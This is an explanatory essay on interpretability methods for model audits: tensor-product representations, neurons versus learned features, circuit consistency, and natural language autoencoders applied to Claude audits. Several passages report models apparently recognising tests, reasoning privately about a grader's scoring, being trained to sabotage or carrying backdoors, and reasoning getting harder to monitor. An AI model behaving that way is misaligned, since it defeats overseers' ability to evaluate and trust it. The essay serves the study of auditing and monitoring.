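A group of neurons is one way for meaning to depend on a combination. Another is for the residual stream itself to contain products. The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same words, so a representation that simply added a vector for each word couldn't tell them apart. Smolensky's tensor products solve this by combining each word, the filler, with its position, the role. In McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the authors, who include Smolensky, propose that trained networks represent structure in this way without anyone designing them to. Their formula for an internal vector is

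*h* = *W*(Σᵢ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ forms the table of all products between their entries, and *W* and *b* turn the summed tables into a vector of the right size.

A filler-role product multiplies two vectors and spreads the result over the whole representation, whereas a gated neuron multiplies two numbers computed from its current input and uses the result to scale one fixed down vector. The network also carries out the neuron's multiplication as a step, while the filler-role formula describes what a representation contains. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that networks compute the tensor product.

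Researchers showed that the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, depends on filler-role pairs by subtracting the vector for one pair and adding the vector for another. One such edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject in the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model continued as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended answer 90 percent of the time on average. A filler-role pair therefore performs well on the intervention test, although the researchers had to specify the possible roles in advance.

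Zhang and McCoy (2026) connect these pairs with learned features in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which give 159 possible pairs. They built a sparse autoencoder from the fitted formula, with one learned feature per pair. It explained about 96 percent of the variance in the sentence representations of six models, compared with 98 percent for autoencoders trained in the usual way. If the formula is right, "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" are related features because they have the same filler.

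A good fit alone doesn't show that each pair's vector is a product of its filler and role. In their experiments on replacing activations, Zhang and McCoy allowed 128 dimensions for 82 fillers and four dimensions for three roles. That is enough for *W* to give every pair an unrelated vector, so those results show only that the pairs add up. McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence by leaving some pairs out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third position. In most settings, the formula still predicted the vectors for these pairs far better than it could have if each pair were a separate concept.

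Filler-role pairs could thus replace or reorganise learned features, which also describe what a representation contains. They don't settle whether the neuron is a useful unit of analysis. We can know that the residual stream contains "polite" as a description of the subject without knowing which neurons or attention heads put it there, or whether any gated neuron did so by multiplying a word by its role.

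## Choosing the unit for a model audit

An audit is a check of a model against a stated concern. The developer's staff may do it before release, or outsiders may do it with whatever access they have. Suppose a bank wants to use Llama 3.1 8B to recommend whether to approve loans, and the concern is that an applicant's nationality affects the recommendation. The bank can test for this by comparing the model's answers for applicants of different nationalities. An auditor who also looks inside the model has to choose a unit of analysis, and the best choice depends on what the auditor intends to claim.

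### Presence, causation and absence

An audit of the model's internals can support three kinds of claim. A presence claim would be that some units respond to nationality while the model assesses an application. A causation claim would be that those units made it reject a particular application. An absence claim would be that nothing in the model lets nationality affect its recommendations.

| Claim | Suitable unit | Evidence needed |
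|---|---|---|
| Presence | a sign-split neuron, or a learned feature if no neuron fits | a description that predicts the unit's activity on new texts |
| Causation | a group of neurons chosen for that output | interventions that change the output as predicted |
| Absence | no single kind | a search that would probably have found the mechanism |

Presence is easiest to establish because one well-tested example is enough. A sign-split neuron is a good first candidate, since it comes straight from the weights. A narrow concept, such as one nationality combined with one occupation, may have no neuron of its own, in which case a learned feature may fit better.

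Neurons have an advantage for testing causal claims because an auditor can subtract one neuron's contribution without changing the rest of the layer's output. Testing a group is safer than testing a single neuron because one member may make up for another, as with the six neurons for "an". Learned features can also support a causal claim, but part of the effect may pass through the dictionary's error term, in which case the auditor would know that the layer matters but not which mechanism in it does.

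The absence of a mechanism is hardest to establish because the search has to cover everything. The contributions of a feed-forward layer's neurons add up exactly to its output, so a search through all the neurons covers the feed-forward layers completely. It can still overlook a mechanism if the neuron descriptions leave out some meanings, or if many neurons each contribute a little to it. It also does not cover attention. Learned features often have narrower meanings than neurons, but a mechanism could lie in activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

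*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". How much a failed search should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the auditor initially thinks a nationality mechanism is 20 percent likely. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 2 percent if the search finds nine in ten such mechanisms, but only to about 15 percent if it finds three in ten.

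The auditor can estimate that success rate by planting a mechanism. For example, they could train some copies of the model to penalise one nationality, then give all the copies to a colleague who doesn't know which have the flaw. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test of this kind, which found that the company's audit methods could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. A model that conceals its sabotage would be a harder test, and planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

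Testing only the model's answers doesn't avoid the problem of proving absence. If changing the nationality in 1,000 randomly chosen applications never changes the recommendation, the true rate of such changes is probably below 0.3 percent. But this holds only for similar applications, and only if the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, so Anthropic's researchers altered its activations to suppress that recognition during the audit.

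Training can also hide a mechanism without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. An auditor who saw only the lower test scores could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

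### Finding candidate units in Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 feed-forward layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons or 917,504 sign-split units. The model computes about 92 million neuron activations for a 200-token loan application.

With so many units, some will by chance seem to respond to nationality. If each unrelated unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the auditor's test, about 918 of them will pass. The auditor should therefore select units on one set of applications and confirm them on another.

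The auditor should measure activations after the gate and before the down vectors, because Arora and colleagues found much larger circuits when they measured the layer's output instead. An auditor who measured the output might conclude that the effect of nationality is too diffuse to explain.

Each neuron's positive and negative activations should then be kept separate. If a neuron's activation is 4 for applicants from one country and −4 for those from another, its average over both groups is zero, and an auditor who looked only at averages would discard it. The sign also matters when interpreting a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the Instruct version of this model, which promotes "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions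 about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its down vector. Reading the down vector without the sign would suggest that the neuron suppresses the name. The neuron's automatic description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention "John".

This example also shows why an auditor should describe what a unit writes as well as what activates it. The neuron does the same thing for password crackers and Gospels, even though the two seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. That is encouraging for explanations of one output at a time, although a neuron can still write different concepts on different occasions.

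### How weak is too weak

Most neurons are only weakly active on any given token, so the auditor needs a threshold for ignoring them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such a threshold on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the selected experts on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They conclude that neurons are already sparse enough to study directly.

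But the right threshold varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 7.8 percent would mean about 36,000 neurons per token, and keeping 21.5 percent about 99,000. An auditor who copied the 7.8 percent figure from the Qwen experiment might discard tens of thousands of neurons that matter.

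Average loss is also a poor guide when auditing for a specific concern. A threshold could leave predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged and still remove the weak activations that determine the outcome of a borderline application. The small contributions from closed gates, which can add up across a layer, would be among the first removed. It would be better to start with a high threshold and lower it until the measured effect of nationality on the recommendation stops changing.

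### Describing and testing the candidates

To describe a unit, the auditor should sample texts from its whole range of activity. Suppose the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are all about French applicants, but it also responds moderately to texts about bakeries. An auditor who described the neuron from only the strongest texts would mistake its response to a baker's application for a response to nationality.

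Tigges and colleagues report that a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent, account for most of its effect on the rest of the model. This is a reason to focus on strong activations, but these ranges cover far more than the ten or twenty top texts that researchers usually inspect. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 27,500 neurons would fall within them on an average token.

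The test texts should include near misses, such as applications that mention foreign food or travel. In Tigges and colleagues' study, a judge using descriptions written by AI agents could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, if the neuron is active in only one passage in 100 and the judge mislabels active and inactive passages at the same rate, the judge will flag about five passages wrongly for every one it flags correctly.

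A description that passes these tests supports a presence claim. To support a causation claim, the auditor could take two applications that differ only in nationality and, for each, measure the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "reject". Suppose this difference is 1.2 for the first application and −0.3 for the second, a gap of 1.5. The auditor then reruns the second application, replacing the activations of 50 selected units with their activations from the first. If the difference rises from −0.3 to 0.9, those units account for 1.2 of the gap, or 80 percent.

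Swapping 50 random units from the same layers should have little effect, and the swap should not change the model's answers to unrelated questions. Without this step, the auditor might blame units that detect nationality but don't influence the decision. A plausible description of a unit is not enough, as the "state" neurons in Arora and colleagues' experiment showed.

An auditor who uses learned features should train the dictionary again from a second random starting point and give most weight to features that appear both times. A "nationality" feature that appears only once might be an accident of that training run. The auditor should also swap the error term by itself. If this closes 0.6 of the 1.5 gap, the labelled features leave 40 percent of the effect unexplained.

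### Automatic descriptions and an audit of moral reasoning

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 917,504 units, too many for anyone to describe by hand, so the research lab Transluce automates the work. Its system collects the texts that most strongly activate each side of a neuron, has a language model propose several descriptions, and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. It also groups the neurons active in a conversation by the similarity of their descriptions and has another language model write a title for each group. The system never checks these titles against the neurons' activations, and neurons with similar descriptions don't necessarily work together.

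Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used this system to study how the model handles moral questions. Their 54 prompts included classic dilemmas, policy questions, role-playing scenarios and 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means one dies. Some versions changed the mechanism, for example from a lever to a military order, and others changed who the people were. The researchers labelled a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in another sense.

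| | Trolley prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical neurons among all listed | about 5% | about 5% |
| Ethical neurons among the ten strongest | about 20% | about 10% |
| Median position of the strongest ethical neuron | 3 | 9 |

If ethical labels were placed at random in the list, the first would typically appear at about position 13. Position 3 is clearly earlier than that, but position 9 is not very different from chance. Some of the highest-ranked neurons had descriptions about the setting rather than ethics, such as the mechanism in a trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's wording may determine which neurons rank highest, and that the model then answers within that frame.

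The researchers call this a hypothesis because they didn't change any activations. The audit supports a presence claim at most. Even that depends on descriptions they didn't check on moral texts, and on a word list that may miss some relevant neurons and include irrelevant ones. Ethics could have considerable influence on the answer even if only a small share of the labels are ethical, and a highly ranked neuron may have no effect on it.

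The data also can't link neurons to particular verdicts. On the trolley prompts, the model recommended intervening 19 times, recommended against it once and gave no definite answer 11 times. The researchers collected these answers and the lists of neurons in separate runs, one of each per prompt, so the neurons listed for a prompt may come from a run in which the model gave a different verdict from the one recorded.

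According to the researchers' reading of the source code, the system lists a neuron only if its activation is among the most extreme 1 in 100,000 at either end of its usual range. On ordinary text, about nine neurons per token would qualify, so even a 1,000-token conversation should produce a list of no more than about 9,200. The actual lists had between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons. Either these conversations differ greatly from the text Transluce used to set the thresholds, or the filter doesn't work as the researchers inferred.

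Swapping activations could test whether wording such as "lever" affects the verdict through neurons associated with machinery. If it does, replacing those neurons' activations with ones from a differently worded version of the same dilemma should change the verdict too.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

An auditor who finds a circuit for one rejected application will want to know whether it explains other rejections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines the same question for five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. The researchers selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of those examples. They did this for neurons and for larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers).

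They measured consistency as the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed the circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on its task, then subtracted the average drop on that task from removing other tasks' circuits.

| Unit and scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
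| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Components recur across examples, but identifying them explains little about how a model performs any particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole feed-forward layers. An auditor who used components as the unit of analysis could find the same circuit in every rejected application and wrongly conclude that it processes nationality, when the model uses those components for many tasks.

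Almost no neurons recurred in 85 percent of a task's examples, so an auditor who required the same neurons in nearly every application might wrongly conclude that there was no mechanism. Part of this inconsistency may come from the size of the circuits. Each contained ten percent of the model's neurons, or at least 22,900, and if only a few hundred matter, the rest could be mostly noise. But neurons were much less consistent than components even when the circuits were smaller. The few neurons that did recur were important, since removing them usually damaged performance on the task more than removing random neurons. One exception was a task that involved working out which of two named people receives something, where removing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy.

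In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of features learned by sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. For a claim about causation, this favours finding a separate circuit for each output and then looking for what the circuits share, such as the directions their neurons write.

The scoring method also affects which components a circuit includes. Integrated gradients and RelP produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were selected with integrated gradients. Agreement between circuits may therefore reflect a shared scoring method more than a shared mechanism, so an audit should name its scoring method and base its conclusions on interventions.

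### Descriptions based on what a neuron does

Automatic descriptions could also become more useful if they covered a neuron's role in circuits. For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. A rare mode could still be the one that matters in an audit. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado".

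Neurons are also convenient for comparing versions of a model. A neuron keeps its place in the layer when a developer trains the model further, so an auditor can compare it directly with the same neuron in the earlier version. A dictionary trained on one version may not suit the next, and Arora and colleagues note that following learned features through training takes additional computation. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, such as backdoors, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally worked better than searching by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an auditor who has such examples and only needs a detector may not need neurons.

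### Turning activations into text

Some recent tools don't require choosing between neurons and learned features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a four-step method for translating the residual stream into ordinary language.

1. Take the residual stream vector at one token, in a middle or late layer.
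2. Give it to a copy of the model that writes a short explanation of the vector.
3. Give only that explanation to a second copy, which tries to reconstruct the vector.
4. Train both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The training goal does not require the explanations to be true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training the copies on text summaries and then penalising large departures from that style.

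The method proved useful in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it replied to one in Russian, the explanations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers found a cause that the developer could fix without having to decide whether the representation of a Russian speaker belonged to a neuron, a group or a learned feature.

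In the same audit, the explanations revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The researchers can't observe such beliefs directly, so they checked whether the frequency of their signs changed as expected. The signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method revealed reasoning, also missing from the output, about how a grader would score the model's work.

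Cases like these suggest that the choice of unit matters less than having a tool that turns activity into text. An auditor could read the explanation at the token where the loan model produces its decision and see whether nationality comes up. However, the explanations sometimes contain invented details. For example, the explanation of a passage about a royal dynasty might include a false claim that the passage names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. For the loan model, an explanation might correctly indicate that nationality is involved but name the wrong country.

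The method can provide some causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", then converted the edit into a change to the residual stream. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the residual stream activity affects the output, but not which neurons or attention heads produced that activity. The method is weakest for claims that something is absent, because the explanation may leave out the 20 to 40 percent of the variance that the reconstruction misses.

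Text tools can also help describe smaller units. The Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Shone and Dunlap applied the Jacobian lens to neurons' output vectors to find out what each neuron writes, which is missing from the automatic description of the "John" neuron. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve on the lens in *Circuits Updates*.

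Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months, because full understanding has proved difficult and translating network activity into text has proved more tractable. Nanda and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

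Another reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on text-producing tools, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.
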